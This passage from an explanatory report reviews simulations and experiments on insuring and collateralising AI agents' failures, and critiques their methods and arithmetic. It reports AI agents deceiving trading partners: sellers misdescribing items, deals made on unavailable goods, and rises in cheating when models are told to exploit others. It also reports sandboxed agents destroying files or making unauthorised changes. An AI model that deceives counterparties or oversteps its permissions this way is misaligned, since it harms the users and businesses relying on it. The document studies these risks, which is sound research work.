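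The match also suggests that the published loss figures count cancelled jobs as jobs without a loss, although the paper defines them as covering only jobs that went ahead. Among those jobs, losses in this case would be down by only about 18%.

### Why take-up depends on the collateral settings

In a third set of runs, Hua and colleagues varied the midpoint and steepness of the collateral curve. Users' losses fell most, by 44%, with a midpoint of 0.20 and a steepness of 10. Failures fell most, by about 31%, with a midpoint of 0.10 and a steepness of 5, settings that require even fairly safe providers to post a large deposit.

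The paper reports lower take-up when the collateral rule is more aggressive, because large deposits put providers off. The terms calculated for the same $100 job with a 15% risk show a different pattern.

| Midpoint and steepness | Collateral | Fair premium | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 5 | $50 | $7.50 | Highest take-up, 0.301 |
| 0.35 and 50 | Less than 1 cent | $15.00 | Lowest take-up, 0.106 |
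| 0.35 and 5 | $27 | $11.00 | Highest final balance, $11,166 |
| 0.10 and 50 | $92 | $1.10 | Lowest final balance, $1,405 |

Take-up was lowest where a typical provider had to post almost no collateral. Without collateral to cover part of the loss, the underwriter charges the user for all of it, and the premium doubles from $7.50 to $15. Any markup makes the cover cost more than the user expects to lose, so only users who are averse to risk or overestimate it will buy. Price explains the low take-up here. Hua and colleagues' explanation fits the opposite end of the range, where the premium is only $1.10 but few providers will lock up $92.

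Hua and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion that more aggressive collateral generally makes the underwriter more solvent. The underwriter's balance was lowest with the $92 deposit and highest with the $27 one, because it earns its margin on the risk it carries. If the provider's deposit covers nearly everything, the underwriter has little to charge for.

The final balance measures how much the underwriter earned, so a low balance does not mean that it was in danger of insolvency. When a $100 job fails, the underwriter loses $8 if the job was backed by $92 of collateral and $73 if it was backed by $27. To measure solvency, the simulation would need to give the underwriter a fixed reserve and record how often losses exhausted it.

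## What did the simulation of an economy with AI insurance find?

In August 2026, researchers simulated an economy of 300 firms that could use AI and insure themselves against its mistakes. When insurance was available, 84% of the firms ended up using AI, compared with 75% when it wasn't, and about one firm went bankrupt per run, down from four. The economy also ended slightly richer. However, the simulation's rules made it easier for a firm to adopt AI when insurance existed, and the fall in bankruptcies depended on a language model that insured nearly every firm using AI.

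Each firm in LABSS, the simulated economy, can hire an AI vendor to do office work and can buy insurance against damage to its own business. The firms are not AI agents trading on their own account, nobody posts collateral, and no user hands over principal. The simulation is still relevant to trade between agents because the operator of a trading agent also has to decide whether to use and insure the agent.

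### Firms, vendors and insurers

Of the 300 firms, 197 are small, 69 medium and 34 large, spread over 11 industries. The average firm has $849,000 in assets and starts with 30% of that in cash. Each firm has fixed scores between 0 and 1 for traits such as risk tolerance, urgency about technology and dependence on AI.

Each run simulates 300 days in 100 three-day rounds. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model from 2025, makes the firms' decisions. It receives a summary of a firm's finances, its recent losses and neighbouring firms' actions, then chooses whether to adopt AI, renew a contract, buy insurance or give up on AI. It also negotiates prices as both buyer and seller.

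The four AI vendors differ in price, usefulness and risk:

| Vendor | List fee for 30 rounds | Gain per round, as a share of the firm's assets | Loss multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $2,800 | 0.086% | 0.62 |
| Beta | $2,200 | 0.101% | 0.82 |
| Gamma | $1,600 | 0.098% | 1.10 |
| Delta | $1,200 | 0.094% | 1.05 |

Four private insurers each start with between $3.0 million and $6.5 million in capital. A backstop insurer with $9.0 million can cover higher-risk firms that cannot find an acceptable private policy.

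The researchers ran the simulation six times, once with insurance and once without for each of three random seeds. Sharing a seed meant that both runs in a pair started with the same firms and the same random draws.

### From a botched task to a loss

The failures came from a real AI agent running on Qwen3-8B. It wrote reports, updated records and cleaned up folders in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where it could do no real damage. A program checked the results of 68,058 of these office tasks and found 5,796 incidents, or about one task in 12.

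The dollar amounts were the researchers' own. They valued an incomplete task at $300, a formatting error at $500, a wrong update to a record at $1,500, an unauthorised change at $8,000 and the destruction of files at $12,000. After adjusting these amounts for the type of task and the size of the firm, they scaled them up again:

loss = task loss × vendor multiplier × (0.45 + 0.70 × AI dependence) × 2.345 × tail multiplier

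The tail multiplier is 1 for small losses and rises steeply for large ones. For a firm that uses Alpha and has typical cash and average dependence on AI, a formatting error in a report causes a task loss of $400 and a final loss of about $520. If the agent destroys files during a clean-up, the task loss is $15,600 and the final loss is about $131,500, or half of an average firm's starting cash. Only failures of this kind can easily bankrupt a firm, and their cost depends mostly on the multipliers.

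The task records contain only one entry per firm per round, enough for a single run, so the runs with the three seeds appear to have replayed the same failures. They also used the same 300 firms, but differed in other ways, such as ordinary business results and which vendors each firm could see.

### Premiums, payouts and the order of settlement

Only a firm that uses AI can buy insurance. Qwen3-8B decides whether the firm wants cover and for how long, and a fixed formula then picks the best policy on offer. The insurers also set their opening prices by formula:

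premium = (expected payout + charge for severe losses + expenses) × (1 + capital load) × market conditions × 2.95

The expected payout depends on recent losses in the firm's industry, the vendor's risk and the firm's dependence on AI. The capital load pays for the reserves an insurer must hold. Market conditions raise the price when an insurer is short of capital or close to its maximum number of policies, when firms have recently made many claims, or when the customer is outside the insurer's preferred industries. No premium can exceed 18% of the firm's assets.

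After a covered incident, the insurer pays the smallest of three amounts:

payout = min(policy limit, coverage rate × (1 − deductible rate) × loss, insurer's spare capital)

The deductible here is a percentage of the loss instead of a fixed sum. The largest private insurer has a coverage rate of 80% and a deductible rate of 22%, so it pays 62.4% of a loss (0.80 × 0.78), up to about 24% of the firm's assets. It pays only for incidents that score at least 0.54 on a severity scale from 0 to 1 and cost at least 0.12% of the firm's assets.

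The timing of the payout matters as much as its size, because the program checks for bankruptcy only after the firm collects the payout. In each round, a firm first pays its fees and premiums. It then receives its ordinary profit and its gain from AI, bears any loss, and collects any insurance payout. If its cash is then below zero, the firm is bankrupt.

Suppose a firm has $400,000 in assets and $120,000 in cash when an agent causes a loss of $130,000. Leaving aside other income and costs, the firm would be $10,000 short and go bankrupt if it were uninsured. If it were insured on the terms above, it would collect $81,120 and continue operating with $71,120 in cash. If the payout arrived one round later, the firm would go bankrupt even with insurance.

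### The reported results

| Average of three runs | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 84.38% | 74.97% |
| Bankruptcies | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Capital index (start = 100) | 103.86 | 101.85 |
| Claimable losses left with firms | $3.08 million | $4.64 million |
| Premiums | $7.80 million | None |
| Claims paid | $4.70 million | None |

The capital index adds up the money held by firms, vendors and insurers. Premiums and payouts only move money among them, so they don't change the total.

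For the three seeds, insurance raised final AI use by 5.92, 13.38 and 8.93 percentage points. The researchers report a one-sided p-value of 0.025, meaning that an average gap at least this large would appear 2.5% of the time if insurance had no effect. Three pairs are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly 19 points, and even that range assumes the seeds were more independent than they were.

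Insurance mainly led firms to adopt AI sooner. Averaged over the whole run, adoption was 28.5 percentage points higher with insurance, but the gap shrank to 9.4 points by the end as firms in the uninsured economy caught up. In both versions, adoption was very fast, rising from zero to at least 75% of firms within 300 days. By comparison, the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal.

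Across the three runs, four firms went bankrupt with insurance and 13 without it. These counts are small, but the difference is easier to believe because insurance pays most of a large loss before the simulation checks for bankruptcy, which is bound to save some firms.

The researchers made 14 further comparisons by raising and lowering seven groups of settings, such as the price of insurance and the severity of losses. In all 14, insurance increased AI use by 3.85 to 12.59 points and the capital index by 1.02 to 2.54 points. It reduced bankruptcies in 13 and made no difference in the other, where premiums were high.

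All 14 comparisons used the first seed, for which the main result was apparently a gap of 5.92 points. In six of the seven groups, raising and lowering the setting each widened the gap. The original settings could happen to be unusually bad for insurance, but more likely any small change can move the gap by several points through chance. Under these rules, the effect looks stable in direction but not in size.

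### Why more firms used AI

Qwen3-8B only partly controls whether a firm adopts AI. It outputs a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1 for how ready the firm is. The program accepts a yes only if the score clears a threshold, which the prompt also includes. The threshold falls over time and as more neighbours adopt AI, and it rises after bad experiences.

Two terms in the threshold depend directly on whether insurance exists. The first concerns how much a firm learns from its neighbours:

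neighbours' AI use, as counted = actual use × (1 − 0.20 × (1 − e))

Without insurance, e is zero, so the program ignores a fifth of the neighbours' AI use. With insurance, e is 0.15, plus 0.70 times the share of neighbours that have cover, plus up to 0.20 if insurers have recently paid claims. The second term simply subtracts a little from the threshold when there is an insurance market:

discount = 0.01 × (0.35 + 0.65 × share of neighbours with cover)

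Suppose that halfway through a run, half of a firm's neighbours use AI. In the insured economy, 40% of the neighbours also have cover, and nobody has recently made a claim.

| | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' AI use, as counted | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| Effect of neighbours on the threshold | −0.061 | −0.080 |
| Direct discount | 0 | −0.006 |
| Total | −0.061 | −0.086 |

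The score the firm needs to adopt AI is about 0.025 lower in the insured economy, even if nothing else about the firm has changed. Raising its urgency about technology by half the full scale would have roughly the same effect. The difference also compounds, because each firm that adopts AI a little earlier lowers the threshold for its neighbours.

Insurance also affects the threshold indirectly. The researchers gave every firm a panic score, which raises its neighbours' thresholds. A severe loss without cover adds to panic with a weight of 0.58, while a paid claim has a weight of only 0.08, and insurance reduces panic further. A payout also makes the firm's memory of the loss fade. The researchers report that panic among the most worried firms peaked at 0.0307 without insurance and 0.0067 with it, though the weights they chose made a lower peak with insurance almost inevitable.

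The assumptions may still be reasonable. The researchers cite a field experiment in Ghana in which rainfall insurance led farmers to make riskier investments, and firms may well trust AI more when their competitors have insured it. But the simulation can't be evidence for an effect that is built into its rules. A pair of runs without the two direct terms would have shown how much of the 9.4-point gap came from them. The researchers report no such runs, and their 14 further comparisons didn't change either term.

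They also offer evidence that the simulated market behaves realistically. For example, AI use grew along an S-shaped curve, as the use of new technologies often does. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that, in general, a pattern in such a simulation does not identify the rule that produced it. Here, a threshold that falls with time and with neighbours' adoption would produce an S-curve regardless of who played the firms. Some of the other tests only confirm that the program worked. One found that firms never considered all four vendors, but the program had shown them at most three. Another found that firms preferred cheaper policies, but the fixed formula had chosen those policies for them.

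### Where the extra capital came from

The researchers conclude that insurance keeps productive firms in business long enough to benefit from AI. Their accounting rules suggest a simpler explanation. Every AI contract adds a fixed gain, so an economy that adopts AI sooner accumulates more of these gains.

An average firm using Beta gains about $860 per round and pays a list fee of about $73. Serious incidents reduce the gain in the round when they occur, and the firm bears their cost separately. Over a whole run, the gain could reach about $86,000, or 10% of the firm's assets. Ordinary business loses an average of 0.008% of assets per round, so the economy would slowly shrink without AI.

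With 28.5 points more AI use over the whole run, the insured economy would have collected roughly $6 million to $7 million more of these built-in gains. The firms saved from bankruptcy can account for only a small part of that. Even if all three in a typical run were of average size and had used AI from the first day, they would have added about $260,000.

Wider use of the AI also led to more damage. Claimable losses were about two-thirds higher in the insured economy, at $7.78 million compared with $4.64 million in the uninsured one. Insurers paid $4.70 million of the insured economy's losses, and firms bore the other $3.08 million. The task failures were identical in both versions, so losses were higher because more firms were using the AI when it failed.

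The extra gains exceeded the extra losses, and the total ended about $2.1 million higher with insurance. But the insurers and the backstop seem to have gained more than that. Together they started with $26.5 million and finished with about 10% more, a gain of around $2.6 million, whereas their capital would not have changed without insurance. Firms and AI vendors together must therefore have ended roughly half a million dollars poorer than in the uninsured economy. The vendors probably collected more in fees with insurance, in which case the firms were worse off by more than half a million.

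Insurance can still be worth buying at that price, but a higher capital index does not show the insured firms benefited on average. They paid $7.80 million in premiums and still bore $3.08 million in claimable losses, more than twice what such losses cost firms in the uninsured economy.

The increase in total capital also depends on how useful AI is. Insurance raised the capital index by 1.02 points when the researchers cut the assumed gain from AI by a tenth, and by 2.32 points when they increased it by a tenth. A straight line through these two results puts the advantage of insurance at zero if the gain is about a quarter smaller than assumed. This estimate is rough because it rests on two comparisons with a single seed, but the margin is clearly not large.

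Real firms have so far seen much less benefit from AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Productivity and assets are different measures, and AI has improved quickly since the survey, but a gain worth 10% of a firm's assets within 300 days is still a generous assumption.

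### Would firms really buy so much insurance?

By the end of the runs with insurance, 82% of all firms and 97% of AI users were insured. They bought insurance even though premiums exceeded the claims paid by about 66%, a markup called the loading. In the simulation of the Agentic Risk Standard, where users compared the premium with their expected loss, only 12.6% of jobs were insured at a loading of 100%.

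The researchers tested how much this depended on the language model by replacing it with fixed rules. The rule-based firms faced the same insurance market, vendors and task failures. They made decisions using scores based on traits such as urgency and risk tolerance, with some randomness added.

| | Language model, with insurance | Fixed rules, with insurance | Language model, without insurance |
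|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 84.38% | 75.84% | 74.97% |
| Firms with cover | 82.14% | 41.42% | None |
| Bankruptcies | 1.33 | 4.67 | 4.33 |

About 55% of the rule-based firms that used AI bought insurance, yet as many rule-based firms went bankrupt as in the economy without insurance. They suffered an average of 79 severe uninsured losses, compared with seven when the language model made the decisions.

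This comparison shows that offering insurance was not enough to bring bankruptcies down to one per run, and that nearly every firm at risk also had to buy it. Insurance may still have saved some of the rule-based firms, but the researchers report no run of those firms without it. The rules also changed how firms chose vendors, bargained and gave up on AI, any of which could affect bankruptcies.

Language models may be more willing than people to buy insurance. *InsurAgent* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B to play residents of the US Gulf Coast deciding whether to buy flood insurance. For most profiles, the model put the probability of buying at 80% or more, while estimates based on a survey of real residents averaged about 25%. It gave the same 80% for every level of income and education, though both considerably affect real people's decisions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 mostly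 gave probabilities above 60%. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), two models choosing between lotteries were also more cautious than people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing.

Neither experiment tested Qwen3-8B, and firms may make insurance decisions differently from homeowners. The 41% coverage among rule-based firms doesn't estimate real demand either, because the researchers chose the cutoff that produced it. But 97% coverage among AI users is probably too high for a voluntary market run by people. It might be realistic if operators let their agents buy insurance.

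A different model or prompt could also have changed the result. The insurance simulation used one model and the same prompt templates throughout. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They cooperated 98.2% of the time when given a plain description of their character and 23.0% when given a more elaborate one of the same character. The same change had a far smaller effect on DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye and colleagues ran each version 30 times and tested four model families.

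### What the researchers left out

The researchers call their simulation a "controlled proof of concept" and write that it does not show that every kind of AI insurance is beneficial. The same task failures occur with and without insurance, so insurance cannot make the simulated AI safer or more dangerous. The simulation leaves out moral hazard and adverse selection, and its insurers can't insist on better monitoring or refuse to cover an unsafe product until the vendor improves it.

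These omissions could bias the result in either direction. Research on insurance against cyberattacks gives some reason to expect carelessness. According to *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), insurance gives firms no added incentive to protect themselves in most of that field's models, and some firms buy cover instead of investing in security.

Insurers in the simulation also pay valid claims at once and never dispute them, which is unrealistic. The researchers suggest a further test in which a loss reduces a firm's cash immediately and the payout arrives one or more rounds later, perhaps only in part. This test could change the bankruptcy result more than any of the 14 they ran, because the firms that insurance saves are those that cannot wait for the money.

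Finally, the simulation has no shock that hits all of a vendor's customers at once, such as a faulty update to Beta's model. This is partly why premiums exceeded claims by $3.10 million.

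## What can simulations of this kind show, and what can they not?

A simulated market computes the consequences of a set of assumptions. How far to trust the result depends on its use. A simulation can check that a scheme's rules are consistent, find trade-offs between its settings, or predict the direction or size of an effect. It can reveal a mistake in the rules with almost no realism, but it must be very realistic to forecast how much money the scheme will save.

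### What each use requires

To check a scheme's rules, a simulation has to run them exactly as written, including in awkward cases such as a provider refusing to post collateral after the user has paid for cover. The simulated agents need not be realistic, because agents that act at random or try every way to cheat are better at finding gaps in the rules. A single bad outcome proves that the rules have a flaw, but a run without bad outcomes does not rule flaws out.

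The formula for cover published by Hua and colleagues leaves out collateral. Their simulation could not reveal this gap because the program has a separate rule that cover starts only when the provider posts its deposit, so the simulation never ran the formula as published.

The collateral experiment by Lei and colleagues has an unresolved problem of the same type. Each seller could spend $18 per round, which Lei and colleagues describe as enough to make two high-quality items and back both with collateral. But the items would cost $8 and the deposits $16, or $24 in total. Suppose the deposits come out of the $18, and buyers refuse high-quality claims without collateral, as theory predicts. A seller could then back one high-quality item and make three low-quality ones, for a profit of $7. Nine honest low-quality items would earn $9, so collateral would give honest sellers a reason to make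 only low-quality goods. If the deposits come from elsewhere, the problem disappears. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on whether deposits count against the $18, but they do not say which version they ran.

Finding trade-offs takes more realism, because the simulated agents have to respond to each setting roughly as real ones would. Hua and colleagues tried 20 versions of their collateral rule, which cut failures by 7% to about 31%. A designer could use these results to choose a rule, but a different rule might do best if providers weighed the deposit against their fee instead of following hand-set odds. Researchers can address this by varying the assumed response along with the settings and keeping only the conclusions that hold throughout. They also need to count every loss, including the good jobs that a strict rule cancels.

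A simulation can predict the direction of an effect only if its rules allow the opposite result. In the simulation by Hua and colleagues, collateral could cancel jobs but could not make a provider more careless, so apart from chance, failures could only fall. The 300-firm economy in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has a similar bias, because its rules directly lowered the threshold for adopting AI when insurance was available. The sellers in the collateral experiment, by contrast, were free to cheat more or less when collateral became available, so the fall in false claims is evidence about how GPT-4o behaves. Lei and colleagues chose their dollar amounts only to put the sellers' options in a certain order of profitability, so the design can support no more than the "directional evidence" they claim.

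Predicting the size of an effect is the hardest. The inputs have to be measured, and the model should first reproduce a real outcome that wasn't used to tune it. Yuan and colleagues did compare their simulated economy with real patterns. Digital industries adopted AI about ten rounds before the others, and large firms were usually ahead of small ones, as official statistics would suggest. But a model can get the order of adopters right and still be badly wrong about how much insurance speeds up adoption, so the 9.4-point gain in AI use in their simulation shouldn't be used as a forecast.

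### What the agents were free to do

The table shows what the participants could decide and what the researchers set by hand in the two insurance simulations and the collateral experiment.

| | Underwritten deals (Hua and colleagues) | Insured economy (Yuan and colleagues) | Optional collateral (Lei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Formulas and random draws | Qwen3-8B, within set thresholds | GPT-4o |
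| Care | Fixed failure rate for each provider | Same task failures in every run | Free choice of high or low quality |
| Cheating | None | None | Free choice to misdescribe an item |
| Entry and exit | Providers refuse jobs at hand-set odds | Same 300 firms, free to start or stop using AI | Same ten sellers and ten buyers |
| Prices | Set by formula | Set by formula, then limited bargaining | Fixed |
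| Insurer failure | Impossible, since it can run up any debt | Insurers can stop selling policies but cannot go bankrupt | No insurer |
| Claims | Always correct | Valid claims paid at once | Buyers choose whether to challenge, and verdicts are always correct |

The two insurance simulations hold the level of care fixed and rule out cheating, so they can't provide evidence on deterrence or moral hazard.

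### Do language models trade as people do?

When participants in a simulation follow formulas, a reader can trace a result back to the formula that caused it. A language model can do things its designers did not specify, which makes the result more informative but harder to explain. It is also unclear whom the model represents.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a classic economics experiment with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private limit on the price they could accept, between $0.75 and $3.25. They took turns posting offers, and a trade happened when a buyer's offer met a seller's. Efficient trading would produce six trades per round at about $2. Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people get close to this within a few rounds, even without knowing one another's limits.

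The table gives the results for the fifth and last round. The model figures are averages over ten runs, and the human figures come from one of Smith's sessions. The price spread measures how far prices strayed from $2, as a percentage of $2.

| | Trades | Price spread | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
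| People | 6 | 3.5% | Not reported |

The models usually improved on the best offer one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 rarely accepted a price until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed, and many rounds reached their limit of 300 turns first. Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but they argue that a slow market is itself a worse one. The smallest model behaved most like people, but the experiment compared only three models, so it can't show that size was the reason.

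Henning and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experimental asset markets in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025). One explanation is that the models are too rational. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) suggests that they may not show typical human errors but could still suit tests of market design, where the theory assumes rational traders. The results for GPT-5.4 do not fit this explanation well. When told to maximise its profit, it held out so persistently for slightly better prices that the market lost a third of the available gains.

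A model's stated plans do not reliably predict its behaviour either. When Lei and colleagues questioned the sellers before each move in the market without collateral, every seller showed an intention to exploit the final rounds, when a bad reputation no longer matters. Yet from the second round onwards, the number of low-quality items on sale stayed between about 10 and 13 per round, with no surge at the end.

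Struski and colleagues point out that high prices are evidence of collusion only if the same models would reach competitive prices without colluding. Similarly, an experiment on collateral needs to establish how much a given model cheats and trades when there is no collateral.

### When the real market consists of agents

Resemblance to people matters a great deal when simulated firms stand for human managers, as they do in the insured economy, but less when AI agents do the trading. In that case, the simulated agents should have the same models, instructions, tools and memory as the ones operators deploy. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3-8B from 2025, so the experiments that used them provide little evidence about agents running on current models. People would still decide which model to deploy and whether to insure it, so a good simulation might need language models for the traders and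 a tested model of human choice for their operators.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, show how much the choice of model and instructions can matter. They built a market for second-hand goods in which 100 agents buy and sell for simulated users. After 30 simulated days, they made copies of the market and gave 20 of the agents a new model, and sometimes new instructions, for another week. They did this for five models in three markets.

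The table shows the percentage of the tested sellers' agreed deals that went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than described.

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit other traders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

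With ordinary instructions, the models look much alike. Malicious instructions hardly mattered for GPT-5.4 mini but quadrupled the problem for GPT-5.4, so an insurer that based its prices on tests of one model would misjudge the risk of the other.

Pressure from sales targets and deadlines had a smaller effect. When Wang and colleagues added it, the agents' attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107. But the agents also agreed on more deals, so the rate rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals. The researchers ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, which is too few times to tell whether such a small change is real.

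### A market for testing safeguards

BazaarBench would be a good place to test collateral and insurance. Its agents can take 31 kinds of action, including haggling, sending photos, arranging shipments and rating each other. The program records who owns each item, what condition it is in and who has promised it to whom. Researchers can check a seller's statements against these records, and they could measure exactly how often a judge of insurance claims decides wrongly. None of the 31 actions lets an agent post collateral, put a payment in escrow or buy insurance, but Wang and colleagues have released the program and the saved markets, so others could add these actions.

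A calculation by Wang and colleagues suggests a cheaper safeguard to compare with insurance and collateral, which is to let buyers inspect goods before paying. Malicious instructions raised the tested agents' average earnings from $20 to $33 a week. The researchers then recalculated earnings on the assumption that any buyer who inspected a missing or misdescribed item would have refused it. Earnings came to $17.65 with ordinary instructions and $18.18 with malicious ones, so inspection would have removed nearly all the profit from cheating. The sellers had no chance to adapt in this recalculation, however. For instance, buyers could not inspect shipped goods, so a calculating cheat would insist on shipping. Still, collateral is worth its cost only if it does better than inspection.

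### A better experiment

A more informative experiment would randomly assign whole markets to one of four arrangements: neither safeguard, collateral only, insurance only, or both. Assigning individual agents would not work, because one agent's cheating affects everyone it trades with. Buyers could inspect goods in all four arrangements. Every agent would receive the same kinds of reports about its own losses and complaints, so that differences between markets could not result from notices that only some agents saw.

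Providers would choose how much care to take. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents similarly decide whether to make a costly effort that others cannot see, while the researchers vary how much of the benefit each agent keeps. In a market for agents' services, providers could decide whether to buy the $3 review from the earlier example, which pays for itself only if they would forfeit a deposit of more than $50 after a loss. Researchers could therefore require a $30 deposit in half of the markets with collateral and a $70 deposit in the rest. If providers respond to the money, many more should buy the review at $70. If they respond only to being told that a deposit exists, the two amounts should have about the same effect.

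Providers could also cheat by keeping the user's money and blaming an accident, and could return under a new name for a small fee. Users would decide whether to buy cover and whether to file claims, including false ones. Insurers would set their own prices, turn customers away and close when their capital ran out.

The claims judge would make no mistakes in some markets and be wrong in 10% or 30% of cases in others. In a randomly chosen half of the markets, a faulty update would raise the chance of failure from 10% to 40% for every agent running on the same model. The researchers would repeat these tests with several models, including a current flagship and a cheap one, and in markets that mix them.

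The number of simulated markets needed to detect a safeguard's effect depends on how much results vary by chance from one market to the next. In the experiment by Lei and colleagues, false sales without collateral averaged 45.8 per run, with a standard deviation of 21.5. If new markets varied as much, each arrangement would need about 14 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halved cheating, and about 56 for one that cut it by a quarter. Lei and colleagues ran five markets per arrangement, and Yuan and colleagues ran three.

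The main outcome would be the total cost to users, including premiums, uncompensated losses and the value of good jobs that never happened. At the end, the researchers would give every provider, including those that had left, the same set of jobs under its own market's terms. This would show whether providers had become more careful or the bad ones had just left.

Strong evidence against the safeguards would be a finding that users were no better off with any of them than without cover, even with a perfect judge and no faulty update. The experiment would have to be precise enough to rule out a worthwhile saving, and the researchers should specify the size of that saving in advance, for example 10% of users' costs. The case for deterrence would fail if providers bought the review just as often, and cheated just as often, whatever they had at stake. Insurance would look harmful if it made providers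 less careful and adding the $70 deposit did not reverse this. If the benefits disappeared once the judge was wrong in 10% of cases, the safeguards would work only for jobs that software can check almost perfectly.

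## Can the risk be priced, and what cover is on sale?

Insurers can price the risk of an AI agent's mistakes, but at the end of 2026 they have to rely mostly on tests and judgement because they have seen few claims. Several companies offer cover anyway, while other insurers are removing cover for AI from their older policies.

### What an insurer needs to know

Before selling a policy, an insurer has to define the event it will pay for, estimate how often that event will happen and how much it will cost, and have a way to verify claims. For the $100 currency exchange, the hard part is estimating how often the agent will fail. The rest is easy, since the loss cannot exceed $100 and a bank receipt shows whether the Canadian dollars arrived.

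A car insurer can look at years of claims by similar drivers, but agents have almost no such history. They also change quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims would concern a different product. An operator can also rewrite an agent's standing instructions or connect a new tool without telling the insurer. An agent that could only read invoices when the policy began may be paying them a month later. Some losses also come from attackers, who look for weaknesses that the last round of tests missed.

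According to Trout and colleagues, reported AI incidents about doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of the models grew about four and a half times a year. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years, though they consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions. The largest losses seem to be growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about refunds, which cost the airline $812. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false AI search results that it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Insurers must hold capital against the largest losses, so cover could become more expensive even as failures become rarer relative to use.

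### Insuring one job at a time

Xu and colleagues propose insuring a single monitored job instead of an agent. They call this an episode, and it consists of a customer, a task, the log of what the agent did, the assets it could damage and the terms of cover. The same model can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another, as their four invented customer types show. Their premium includes an extra charge for the worst 5% of outcomes. The deductibles and limits below follow from their default rules.

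| Customer's use of the agent | Average assets at risk | Cost of a human review | Deductible | Coverage limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | $2,000 | $20 | $100 | $5,000 |
| Customer support | $12,000 | $45 | $600 | $9,600 |
| Writing software | $35,000 | $80 | $1,750 | $28,000 |
| Financial operations | $250,000 | $220 | $2,000 | $200,000 |

If an insurer charged all four the same price, the low-risk customers would subsidize the financial ones and then leave, a problem known as adverse selection.

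The method works only for an agent with a defined role, meaning one kind of task, limited permissions and a record of similar jobs. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past jobs an insurer needs grows in proportion to the number of features it has to track. A general-purpose assistant has no natural list of features, so they regard it as uninsurable until someone narrows its role.

The insurer turns a log into a price in five steps:

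1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting.
2. It scores each action for irreversibility, reach, uncertainty, timing and how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused a loss. The irreversibility score multiplies a weighted total of the others, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.
3. It combines the action scores into one score for the job, R, giving 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the riskiest ones.
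4. It converts R into a chance of failure, 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)).
5. It multiplies that chance by the likely cost, adjusts for the terms of cover, and adds charges for severe losses and administration.

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent repairs the way a program reads dates and then updates a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test something and score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081 because the edit is easy to undo. Updating the live database without a trial run scores 0.621. The job's score comes to 0.290, which gives a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is:

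premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × average loss in the worst 5% of cases + $50

Xu and colleagues put the average loss in the worst 5% of cases at $18,327, which makes the premium $12,324. That average is too low. If 22% of such jobs lose an average of $29,200, the worst 5% must lose at least that much on average, so the premium should be at least $15,586.

The example also gets the job's score wrong. The published settings average the riskiest fifth of the actions, which is two actions here, but the example counts only the database update. Averaging both lowers the chance of failure to 13%. The two corrections nearly offset each other, and the premium becomes about $12,800.

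The second correction matters more for safety. If the estimated chance of failure is above 15%, the insurer's software is supposed to pause the agent before an action that is hard to undo. At 22%, it would stop the database update and call in an engineer for $80, while at 13% it would let the update go ahead. Few customers would pay $12,000 to insure a date repair, so in practice the method is mainly useful for deciding when to pay for a review.

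The insurer can also start with a price for the type of task and adjust it during the job as the log grows. In the example, the premium would rise almost fivefold at the database update. This keeps the premium in line with the risk, but the customer has to pay more if a routine job turns out to be dangerous.

Xu and colleagues calculate that a premium in the style of the Agentic Risk Standard would be only $3,732 for the same job, and they criticise it for being lower than the expected loss. This comparison is unfair because it ignores the provider's collateral.

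### How well did the method work?

In tests on 25,000 simulated jobs, the average pricing error was $17,700 with one price for everyone and $569 with prices based on logs. However, the program that created each job first drew a hidden chance of failure and then generated a log to match, so the risk was far easier to estimate from these logs than from real ones.

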